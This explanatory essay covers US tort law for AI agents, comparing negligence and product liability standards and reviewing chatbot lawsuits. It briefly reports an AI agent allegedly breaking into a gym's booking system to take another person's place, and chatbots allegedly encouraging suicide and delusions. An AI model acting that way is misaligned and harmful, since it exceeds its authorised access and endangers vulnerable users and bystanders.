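# Product standards and person standards of care for AI agents

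## How the law decides who pays for an accident

Courts have two main ways of judging an accident. They can ask whether a person was careful enough, or they can ask whether a product was defective, sometimes without asking whether anybody was careless. The choice is usually easy, because it is clear whether the case concerns a person, such as a driver, or a product, such as a toaster. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as buying, booking, driving or changing files, to carry out tasks with little step-by-step human direction. They are harder to classify because companies build and sell them like products, but they do work that people do. A court that treats an agent as a machine can therefore reach a different result on the same facts from a court that compares it with a careful worker.

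Small disputes of this kind have already begun. An Australian man sent an AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class, and it allegedly broke into the gym's reservations and took someone else's place, according to Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). In more serious cases, a core dispute is whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented.

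### What an injured person has to prove

A tort is an act, or a failure to act, that causes harm for which the law gives a remedy. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case before legislatures began adding statutes. Tort law aims to compensate victims, deter dangerous behaviour and sometimes punish, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

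The default rule is negligence, which means liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person (the plaintiff) has to prove four things against the person or company they are suing (the defendant): duty, breach, damage and causation.

Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff some care. Motorists owe it to pedestrians and other drivers, and doctors owe their patients the care and prudence usual in their profession. Courts ordinarily find a duty where someone's conduct creates a risk of physical injury. They are more reluctant where the plaintiff has only lost money, which could matter a good deal for AI agents that shop and negotiate. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and argues that under existing negligence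 law the customer cannot recover from the developer or anyone else.

A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires. That level is the care a reasonably careful person would take in the same situation. *401. Basic Standard of Care*, a California jury instruction published by Justia, says that people are negligent if they do something such a person would not do, or fail to do something such a person would do. The standard does not require perfection, so someone can have an accident without being negligent.

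The plaintiff must also have suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise, usually personal injury or harm to property. A driver who texts at the wheel but doesn't hit anything therefore owes no compensation.

To prove causation, a victim must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two is direct enough. The second requirement typically limits liability to harm the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. Under the first, a developer that skipped a safety test can escape liability if the test would not have caught the fault. The first requirement is often hard to meet with AI. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that even a well-made system makes mistakes, so a victim may be unable to show that more careful development would have prevented a particular one. It suggests borrowing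 a rule from medical malpractice, under which a patient who lost a chance of recovery receives the total harm multiplied by the probability that the doctor's error caused it. If that probability is 30% and the harm comes to $1 million, the patient receives $300,000.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. The best-known example is product liability, the body of law that makes sellers and makers pay for harm caused by defective products. The plaintiff still has plenty to prove: that the defendant sold the product, that it was in the business of selling such products, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. The plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Under a rule that most states have adopted, a seller is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care". CALI's *Product Liability Based on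 Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reprints that rule along with the three kinds of defect in the 1998 restatement of product law by the American Law Institute, a body that publishes influential summaries of American law:

- A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from its intended design.
- A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, which every unit shares.
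- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

Plaintiffs can lose a verdict by blurring these categories. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court overturned a $215,380 award against Ford to a man whose pickup's rear axle had come loose. The jury had found a manufacturing defect, but the trial judge had never asked it whether the truck departed from Ford's own specifications. The jurors might therefore have been objecting to the design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof that a safer alternative existed.

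How courts classify a defect may determine how strict "strict" liability is for AI agents. Most harmful AI outputs come from training rather than a faulty sensor or component, so Herbosch expects courts to treat them as design defects. American courts judge designs either by what consumers expect or by weighing risks against benefits, and the weighing test closely resembles negligence.

### The Hand formula

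"Reasonable care" is vague, but the American Law Institute's restatement of negligence law, quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists three main factors for judging it: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of precautions to reduce the risk. Judge Learned Hand had expressed the same factors algebraically decades earlier in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge.

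In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. A tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted its mooring lines badly, and it drifted off with five other barges and struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but nobody called them because the bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose. The men who handled the lines were plainly at fault. The remaining question was whether the barge's owner had also been careless by leaving it unattended.

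Hand answered with three quantities. P is the probability that the accident happens, L is the loss if it does, and B is the burden of adequate precautions. An owner who skips the precautions is liable if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. In a crowded wartime harbour, with crews constantly moving barges, the court thought it fair to require someone aboard during daylight working hours. The barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

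Some made-up numbers show how the formula works. Say a watchman costs $60 a night, a barge has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking loose, and the loss would be $10,000. P × L is $100, so an owner who saves the $60 is negligent. But this assumes that the watchman removes the whole risk, and few precautions do that. The benefit to count, according to the teaching handout *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, is the amount by which the precaution reduces expected accident costs. If the watchman only halves the chance of an accident, the owner would be spending $60 to save $50 and may do without him. Writing P₀ for the probability without the precaution and P₁ for the probability with it, the test becomes

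B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Where a company could add several precautions one after another, each has to justify its own extra cost, given those already in place.

Juries do not always decide negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a case from the 2000s, Maria Calles argued that childproofing Scripto's lighters would have cost $50 million and avoided $200 million to $270 million in damages. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a jury could infer negligence from the facts, and the parties settled. Ford calculated in the 1970s that an $11 safety feature for its Pinto car would cost $137 million across all the cars and avoid $49.5 million in harm, but the jury still found Ford negligent.

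*The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, the law review article from which these figures come, offers a way to reconcile the two cases. It proposes that before adding up any totals, a court should compare the person who would pay most for the extra safety with the person who stands to lose most without it. An extra $11 on the price of a car is small compared with one driver's risk of burning to death. Jurors may instead be recoiling from a company that puts a price on deaths. Either way, a developer could still be found liable even if its own calculation puts B above P × L.

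Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* makes a separate criticism of what happens when the formula works as intended. A company that has taken every precaution worth its cost owes nothing in negligence for the accidents that still occur, so the victims bear those losses themselves.

### Developers, deployers, users and bystanders

The developer is the company that trains an AI model or builds the agent on it. The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent into use. A user gives the agent instructions or relies on what it does, and a bystander is anyone else the agent harms. If a pharmacy chain buys an agent to renew prescriptions, the software company that built it is the developer, the chain is the deployer, and a patient who asks for a refill is a user. If the agent sends the wrong sedative and the drowsy patient runs over a pedestrian, the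 pedestrian is a bystander. One person can fill two roles, as the Australian gym-goer probably did by using his own agent on a booking system.

Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through their prices, so Herbosch thinks they are generally best placed to prevent harm. But a doctor who relies on an AI tool knowing its error rate has also made a choice, and Herbosch would hold such people responsible to the extent that they could understand the risk. The victim may have had no choice. Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), contrasts a driver who decides to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in the treatment.

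Several parties can be liable for one injury. Under a standard California jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor in the harm cannot avoid responsibility just because someone else's conduct was too. A pharmacy that ignored warning signs would therefore be unlikely to escape liability by blaming the developer.

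### The artefact, the behaviour and the company's conduct

When an agent causes harm, a court can ask whether the finished agent that the company sold was defective, which is the approach of product liability. It can instead ask whether a careful person would have done what the agent did. Since an agent is not a legal person and cannot owe damages, someone else would then have to pay under what lawyers call vicarious liability, much as an employer pays for an employee's carelessness at work. Or, in an ordinary negligence claim, the court can ask whether the company took reasonable care in building, testing and releasing the agent.

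The answers can differ for the same accident. A company may test for months and still sell a defective agent. An agent with an excellent record and the safest possible design may still do something that no careful person would do. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that gives a powerful unreleased model to a private party who evidently cannot use it safely. If no redesign could have prevented the misuse, the model has no design defect, but the developer was still careless to hand it over.

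The law is partly unsettled on which of these a court will examine. In Ramakrishnan's view, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, because no state's courts have clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, as the law now stands, judges who think AI benefits society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was at fault in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that product law govern cases where the AI works as a bounded tool and a defect in the tool does the damage. Where a person and an AI system have shared authority over a longer task, courts would instead look at how they divided the planning.

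### An invented example: the refill agent

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an AI agent handles 10 million prescription refills a year and causes 8 serious injuries. Competent pharmacists doing the same work cause 20. Each injury costs $1 million.

The agent currently lacks two available improvements. Fix A costs 10 cents a refill. Fix B goes on top of Fix A and costs another 40 cents a refill.

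| Who handles the refills | Serious injuries a year | Yearly cost of the fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent pharmacists | 20 | none |
| The agent as it is | 8 | none |
| The agent with Fix A | 3 | $1 million |
| The agent with Fix A and Fix B | 2 | $5 million ($1 million for A, $4 million for B) |

One of the 8 injured patients sues. Does the agent meet the standard for a product, the standard for a person, both, or neither?

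## Does the law judge products more strictly than people?

The law is stricter with products than with people for manufacturing defects, where a company is liable even if it did everything right. The difference is much smaller for design and warning defects, because most American courts now judge those by tests close to negligence. The negligence standard for people is also stricter than it sounds. The case for holding AI agents to a higher safety bar often starts from the broader idea that the law is stricter with products overall.

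### How strict product liability developed

In the nineteenth century, a manufacturer generally owed care only to whoever had bought from it directly, a restriction lawyers call privity. So someone who bought a machine from a dealer usually couldn't sue the manufacturer for carelessness. New York's courts made an exception for things like mislabelled poison, which would probably injure anyone who got hold of them.

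In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), the New York Court of Appeals applied that exception to cars. Donald MacPherson's Buick was moving at eight miles an hour when a wheel's wooden spokes crumbled and the collapse threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes care to people it has no contract with if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without new tests.

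This was still a negligence rule, since MacPherson relied on evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. But the rule was demanding. Buick had to pay for failing to test the wheel even though, according to the dissenting judge, the wheel company was reputable and had sold Buick 80,000 wheels, none of which had previously turned out to be made of defective wood.

By the 1940s, a plaintiff could sometimes win a negligence case without identifying anything the company had done wrong. In the Supreme Court of California's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles into a restaurant refrigerator when one exploded in her hand and cut it deeply. She admitted she couldn't show any specific careless act. She relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence if the defendant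 had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury and such accidents don't ordinarily happen without negligence. The bottler presented evidence that it regulated the gas pressure and inspected the glass at several stages. The court held that the jury could decide whether this evidence was enough to rebut the inference, and upheld the verdict for Escola.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the reasoning "needlessly circuitous". He argued that if a jury could find against a company however good its evidence of care, the court was already imposing liability without negligence and calling it negligence. He wanted courts to hold manufacturers liable openly for injuries from defective products, partly because manufacturers could insure against the cost and spread it among their customers.

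The same court, the Supreme Court of California, adopted Traynor's rule 19 years later in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963). William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. A jury awarded him $65,000. The manufacturer appealed, arguing that Greenman had waited too long to notify it that it had broken a warranty. Traynor wrote for a unanimous court that the delay did not matter and that Greenman did not need a warranty. Under the court's rule, a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone.

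Greenman might well have won without the new rule. His experts testified that the machine's screws were inadequate and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. The court accepted that the jury could reasonably have found negligence. A plaintiff who challenges a design today would bring much the same evidence.

In 1965 the American Law Institute wrote strict liability into section 402A of its second restatement of tort law. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes this as a consumer expectations test, under which a seller was liable for a product that ordinary consumers would consider unreasonably dangerous. At the time, most product cases involved manufacturing defects, such as a bottle with a hairline crack.

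### Design and warning claims moved back towards negligence

In the following decades, plaintiffs increasingly sued over products that had been made as designed. A court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with its blueprint, but that comparison doesn't help when the complaint is about the blueprint. The arguments for strict liability were also weaker for design claims, in Sharkey's account, so courts began asking juries whether a design's benefits outweighed its risks.

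The Institute's third restatement, published in 1998, kept strict liability for manufacturing defects. For design defects, it required plaintiffs to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer design whose omission made the product not reasonably safe. Sharkey says few courts have adopted this especially demanding requirement. But most courts now use some form of risk-utility test for designs and ask whether warnings were reasonable.

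California's standard jury instruction on risk and benefit, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, shows the overlap with negligence. Jurors should consider how serious the harm could be, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible and what that design would have cost. The seriousness, likelihood and cost are essentially the L, P and B of the Hand formula.

Ramakrishnan therefore considers the risk-utility test "quite close" to negligence. He argues that even the manufacturing-defect and consumer-expectations tests mostly work like *res ipsa loquitur*, except that the company cannot rebut the inference that it was careless. This argument seems less convincing for manufacturing defects, because a factory that takes every reasonable precaution will still produce the occasional cracked bottle, and its owner has to pay for the injuries.

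Design liability also remains stricter than negligence in a few ways:

- Under the California instruction, the burden of proof falls on the manufacturer, not on the plaintiff as in negligence. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the plaintiff wins unless the manufacturer proves that the benefits outweigh the risks.
- The jury judges the finished product, so the plaintiff doesn't have to find out what the company's engineers did or failed to do.
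- Liability can extend to everyone in the chain of distribution, including a shop that had no way of knowing the design was bad.

Some courts have gone further and assumed that the company knew about the danger. In *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine Co.* (1974), the Oregon Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable company would have sold an industrial sanding machine if it had known the risk, whether or not it could have known. The 1998 restatement counts only foreseeable design risks, which removes this difference between the product and person standards where courts follow it. The choice between these two approaches could decide a case when an agent fails in a way its developer could not have predicted.

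These differences matter most when there is little evidence. If both sides have good evidence about the risks, the benefits and the cost of a safer design, a jury applying the risk-utility test will usually answer the same question as a jury deciding negligence. If Herbosch is right that courts will treat most AI failures as design defects, the truly strict part of product law will rarely apply to agents. It might cover, for example, a corrupted copy of a model on one customer's server.

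### Negligence does not excuse people for doing their best

In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay ignited and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment and should not be liable for lacking intelligence. The court instead compared him with a person of ordinary prudence. Chief Justice Tindal said that if the law used each person's own judgment, liability would vary as much as the length of people's feet.

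Courts also hold clumsy people to the ordinary standard of care. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that the accidents of someone born hasty and awkward are just as troublesome to his neighbours as careless ones. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal even required a learner driver to meet the standard of a competent, experienced one. But courts generally make allowances for children and for physical disabilities.

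So people can be liable even after honestly doing their best, which makes negligence partly strict. They also can't rely on a good record, because the standard applies to each act. A pharmacist who picks up the wrong bottle after thirty years of perfect work has probably been negligent, even though every pharmacist eventually makes such a mistake. In the refill example, many of the 20 injuries that competent pharmacists cause each year could lead to successful negligence claims.

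Professionals must show the care and skill normal in their profession, and inexperience does not lower that standard. The law is easier on doctors than on most defendants in one respect. Courts have traditionally let medical custom set the standard, whereas in most other fields following custom is only evidence of reasonable care.

Professionals have also largely escaped strict liability. According to Sharkey, courts have been wary of applying it to services and have exempted physicians, accountants, engineers, architects and travel agents. Traynor, who did more than any other judge to establish strict liability for products, thought that people who sell advice should be liable only for negligent or intentional wrongs. The law is therefore stricter with products than with professionals. A careful surgeon owes nothing if an operation goes badly, but the manufacturer of a scalpel with a hidden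 crack must pay for the harm it causes, however careful the manufacturer was.

The surgeon's employer is in a different position, because employers usually have to pay for their employees' carelessness at work, even if they hired, trained and supervised those employees well. But as Ramakrishnan points out, the employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, which is often negligence.

### Who wins at trial

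If the law were much harder on products, one might expect people who sue over products to win more often than people who sue drivers or doctors. In state trials in 2005, they won less often than people who sued over car accidents. Compared with people who sued over medical malpractice, they did much better in asbestos cases and slightly worse in cases over other products. Cohen (2009), in *Tort Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*, reports these results from a US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey:

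| Type of case | Usual standard | Trials | Plaintiffs won | Median award to winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car accidents | Ordinary negligence | 8,844 | 64.3% | $15,000 |
| Medical malpractice | Professional negligence | 2,397 | 22.7% | $400,000 |
| Products other than asbestos | Product liability | 265 | 19.6% | $500,000 |
| Asbestos | Product liability | 82 | 54.9% | $682,000 |

Plaintiffs won car-accident trials more than three times as often as trials over products other than asbestos. But this gap is weak evidence about how strict the legal standards are, because something other than the standard must have a large effect on who wins. In the same table, asbestos plaintiffs won more than half their trials, while other product plaintiffs won 20% of theirs under the same body of law.

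Part of the explanation is that very few cases reach trial. In 2005 about 4% of tort cases did, and jury trials seem to have become rarer since. In 2024 juries decided between 0% and 2.3% of tort cases in the states and territories that published figures, according to *How Low Can They Go?*, a digest of court statistics by the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group. The other cases mostly end in settlement or dismissal, and they may be quite different from the ones juries see.

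A simple model shows why. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is p, the defendant thinks it is q, the damages would be J, and a trial would cost each side C. The plaintiff will accept any settlement above pJ − C, and the defendant will pay anything up to qJ + C. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, which means that

(p − q) × J > 2C

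With damages of $500,000 and costs of $100,000 each, a case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win is more than 40 percentage points higher than the defendant's. If the law becomes stricter and both sides raise their estimates by 20 points, the gap between them stays the same. A case that would have settled before still settles, but for about $100,000 more, so the stricter law helps the plaintiff without adding any wins at trial.

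The two sides may also have different amounts at stake. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* infers from data on judges' cases that tried cases are unrepresentative of filed ones, and that defendants have more at stake than plaintiffs in tort cases. The difference could be especially large in design claims, because every unit shares the design and losing one case may encourage many more. A manufacturer therefore has reason to settle the claims it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Plaintiffs would then lose most product trials even if the law strongly favoured them. The developer of a widely used agent would have the same incentive, so the first few verdicts in AI cases may be a poor guide to how strict the law is.

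Changes in the mix of cases can also shift win rates substantially. In *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, Lahav and Siegelman found that plaintiffs' win rate in federal civil cases fell from 70% to 30% between 1985 and 1995, and that a changing mix of cases could account for about 60% of the fall. Gelbach (2016) generalizes an earlier result by the economist Steven Shavell, proving that any plaintiff win rate is possible once the parties choose which cases to litigate.

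The 2005 figures therefore don't show whether courts are lenient or strict with products, so the claim that products face a stricter standard has to rest on the legal rules.

### The standards compared

| Standard | What the court compares | Is fault necessary? | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary negligence | What someone did with what a reasonably careful person would have done | Yes, but doing one's honest best is no defence | The careless person or company |
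| Professional negligence | The professional's work with the care and skill normal in the profession | Yes | The professional, and often an employer |
| Vicarious liability | The employee's conduct with the standard for that work | Yes for the employee, no for the employer | The employer, though the employee is usually liable too |
| Manufacturing defect | One unit with its intended design | No | The manufacturer and other sellers |
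| Design defect, consumer-expectations test | The product's safety with what an ordinary consumer would expect | No | The manufacturer and other sellers |
| Design defect, risk-utility test | The design's risks with its benefits, usually against a safer design | Formally no, but the test is close to negligence | The manufacturer and other sellers |
| Warning defect | The warnings given with reasonable ones | Formally no, but the test is close to negligence | The manufacturer and other sellers |

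## When an AI agent counts as a product

A court can apply product liability to an AI agent only if the agent is a product and the defendant sold or distributed it. Otherwise the injured person usually has to prove negligence. American law has not settled whether AI is a product. Some bills would declare that it is, but for now most American plaintiffs depend on how judges extend older case law. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software.

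### Services and information

The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. A chair qualifies, but software is harder to classify. Courts have traditionally hesitated to call it a product, according to *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

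Software can be hard to classify as a product because it can look like a service. A California court quoted by Sharkey defined a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". The court said that whether a service is defective depends on what was reasonable given the provider's skill, training and knowledge. That test is very close to professional negligence, so a judge who calls something a service has largely chosen the person standard.

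Software can also look like information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had gathered using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and sued its publisher. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected their product liability claims, reasoning that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not.

The court distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products. It reasoned that a chart is a technical tool that people use directly, while the guide was more like a book on how to use a chart. Later courts followed *Winter* in cases about travel guides, nursing textbooks, magazine articles and diet books.

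The distinction between the book and the chart seems weak, because a forager who checks a mushroom against a picture before eating it uses the book much as a pilot uses a chart. Sharkey notes that an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom, and doubts that the case should depend on the form the information came in.

### Looking to the purposes of product liability

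Sharkey instead proposes a functional test. Courts would ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply to software, rather than whether software is tangible. The main question would be whether a company mass-produces something that can cause widespread harm. The 1998 restatement offers some support for this test because, under it, courts consider the policies behind strict liability when the definition of a product gives no clear answer.

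Some courts already consider mass distribution when deciding whether something is a product. A federal court in Hawaii held that scuba lessons were not a product, partly because the company offered them to a small group of customers rather than to the general public. An Ohio court held that a one-of-a-kind swimming pool was not a product because the builder had no mass market over which to spread the cost of accidents. But the federal appeals court in New York held that navigation charts were products because every buyer got the same chart.

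Under this approach, off-the-shelf software would be a product and tailor-made software a service. ChatGPT would probably be a product, since everyone starts with the same underlying system. Sharkey thinks an agent trained on one law firm's files to imitate that firm's work may be more like a service. The refill agent looks like a product if its developer sells the same agent to every pharmacy, but a version built around one chain's records and procedures might not.

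Mass production can't be the only test, because publishers mass-produce books too, and *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* would then count as a product just as a chart would. Anyone who wants to keep books out of product law needs another reason, such as protecting the free exchange of ideas, which again raises the question of whether an AI system's output is more like a tool or a text.

### Apps and social media

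Judges have disagreed even about a single app. In August 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was not a product. A month later the same court held in *Brookes v. Lyft* that it was. The plaintiff, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver, argued that the app was dangerous because drivers had to take their eyes off the road to answer its prompts. The court thought Lyft was in the best position to control that risk.

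The most detailed appellate ruling is *Ameer v. Lyft, Inc.* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 2025). Andrew Ameer was driving for Lyft in St. Louis in 2020 when he accepted a ride request from an account with a false name, a false email address and an anonymous payment method. The people waiting for him were minors who planned to steal his car, and one of them shot and killed him. His mother sued Lyft, but the trial judge agreed with the company that its app was not a product and dismissed the case.

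The appeals court reversed that decision. It held that a plaintiff with a claim like this must show two things:

- The app is similar enough to a tangible product.
- The death resulted from a defect in the app itself, and not from problems with the company's services or business model.

The court found the app similar enough to count as a product because Lyft had designed it, released it to the general public and profited from people's reliance on it. Giving the app away did not matter, since a company can put a product into circulation without selling it. Ameer's mother alleged that the app was defective because it lacked identity checks that Lyft already used in other states. The court worried that Lyft would have a reason to remove those checks elsewhere if it could not be liable for leaving them out in Missouri.

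Judge Torbitzky dissented in part, objecting to the finding that the alleged defect was in the app (Illinois Lawyer Now, *Missouri State Appellate Panel Allows Plaintiff to State a Claim*, 2025). The objection has some merit because weak identity checks, though a feature of the software, also reflect a business decision about which passengers to accept.

Courts disagree about whether ride-hailing apps are products. The Missouri Court of Appeals listed three rulings that they are and three that they are not. The wording of a state's statute can matter too. The law firm Dechert (2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal judge in Ohio asked the state's supreme court whether Ohio's product liability act bars common-law claims over an app. The judge framed the question on the assumption that an app is not a product under the act.

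In 2023, two California courts reached opposite conclusions about whether product liability law applies to social media. In the federal litigation over teenage addiction, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers examined the individual features that the plaintiffs complained about, such as endless feeds and missing screen-time limits, instead of classifying whole platforms. She asked whether each feature was more like a physical object or more like ideas and expression, and allowed product claims over several of them.

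The state court considered the platforms as a whole and held that they were not products. It accepted that users shared a common algorithm but said they did not have a common experience of it, whereas product law assumes that "a product is a static thing". If that reasoning is right, it applies even more strongly to an AI agent, which may do something different for every user.

The state court still let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. In September 2026, teenagers and social media companies were arguing in California state court over evidence for an upcoming round of test trials, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Plaintiffs who lose the argument over product status can therefore still pursue their cases, though what they have to prove may change.

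### The Character.AI ruling

The first major ruling on a chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son Sewell killed himself after long conversations with AI personas on the app Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which argued that the app was a service.

In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for claims that arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia objected to what the characters said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

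This makes the exception for ideas quite narrow. Almost anything a chatbot says results from some design choice, so a plaintiff can usually describe a complaint about words as a complaint about design. Human mannerisms are particularly hard to classify as one or the other, because a chatbot's mannerisms consist largely of its words.

The company also argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. At that early stage of the case, the judge was not prepared to hold that it was. The free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. If a higher court decided that chatbot output is speech, judges would have to distinguish the app from its ideas much more carefully.

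*Garcia* is also weaker authority than its fame suggests. The court was deciding whether the case could proceed, so it assumed Garcia's allegations were true and did not decide whether the app was defective. In July 2025 it refused to let the company appeal early, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of teaching slides from George Mason University. Character.AI later settled (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026), so the ruling never went through an ordinary appeal.

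### The cases of 2026

Plaintiffs have brought many more chatbot cases since then, mostly against OpenAI. The main orders of 2026 in those cases dealt with procedure and left product status open:

- In February a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases together under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI released it without enough safety testing, according to the National Law Review. Despite the name, the order decided only that the cases were complex and belonged together. OpenAI supported the grouping, and two of the plaintiffs opposed it.
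- In April the federal judge Richard Seeborg let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its case against OpenAI. The company had argued that a parallel case in state court should end the federal one, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

Companies are now asking judges to decide the question directly. In May, Google asked a court to dismiss a father's case over his son's suicide, arguing that product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's "dynamic outputs", according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). This argument resembles the California state court's point about static things. In October, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three cases over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that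 ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time. In November, a product liability case against Google reached federal court in California. A North Carolina couple allege that the Gemini chatbot on a school laptop coached their 13-year-old daughter to plan her suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

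Some plaintiffs can sue over an AI agent's output without showing that the agent is a product. In July, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google for defamation over false accusations by its Bard chatbot, according to Claims Journal (2026). A defamation claim treats the chatbot's output as a statement rather than a product.

### Agents act as well as speak

The disputes over chatbots are mostly about words that a person read and then acted on. An agent can cause harm without anyone acting on its words. If the refill agent sends a patient the wrong sedative, the patient's complaint is about what the agent did rather than an idea it expressed. The mushroom guide in *Winter* could only give readers information, so the case seems a poor fit for agents, and companies should find it harder to defend an agent's actions as speech.

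But acting also makes an agent look more like a service. An agent that renews a prescription is doing a pharmacist's work, and Missouri's courts have refused to apply product liability to medical services. A developer could argue that its agent provides the same service and should face the same negligence standard. The California definition of a service weakens this argument because it covers only *human* action, but the court that wrote it presumably had no reason to consider software that does a professional's job.

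The second part of the *Ameer* test would also be hard to apply. Lyft's app connected people to a ride that a human driver provided, so a court could at least try to separate a defect in the app from a problem with the service. When an agent performs the whole task, the software provides the service, so a bad refill is a failure of both. A court could reasonably find that enough for product liability because no human is performing the service. It could also conclude that the test no longer separates the two kinds of failure.

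Many systems will both give advice and take actions. OpenAI began rolling out autonomous agents inside ChatGPT in October 2026. Under Judge Gonzalez Rogers's method of classifying each feature separately, a court could treat a purchase or a deleted file as the work of a product and leave open how to classify the advice that came before it. That seems more workable than classifying the whole system as one thing, although a plaintiff injured by a mixture of advice and action might still face two standards in one case.

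### Agents that nobody sold

Even if courts decide that agents are products, product liability covers only those that a company has sold or otherwise distributed. Ramakrishnan describes several situations in which it would not help the victim:

- **Theft.** A developer guards its model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) badly, and an insider steals them and uses the model to kill people.
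- **Transfer for testing.** A developer sends a model to the government for classified safety tests without proper precautions, and a foreign adversary intercepts it.
- **Private access.** A developer gives an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking the tester properly, and a malicious employee there misuses it.
- **Non-commercial open release.** A developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, with no commercial motive, and the model leads a teenager to self-harm.
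- **Internal use.** A developer uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent. The agent encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother.

Negligence could apply to all of these. The open release is the least certain example, because a developer that publishes a model to promote its other business has arguably distributed it commercially.

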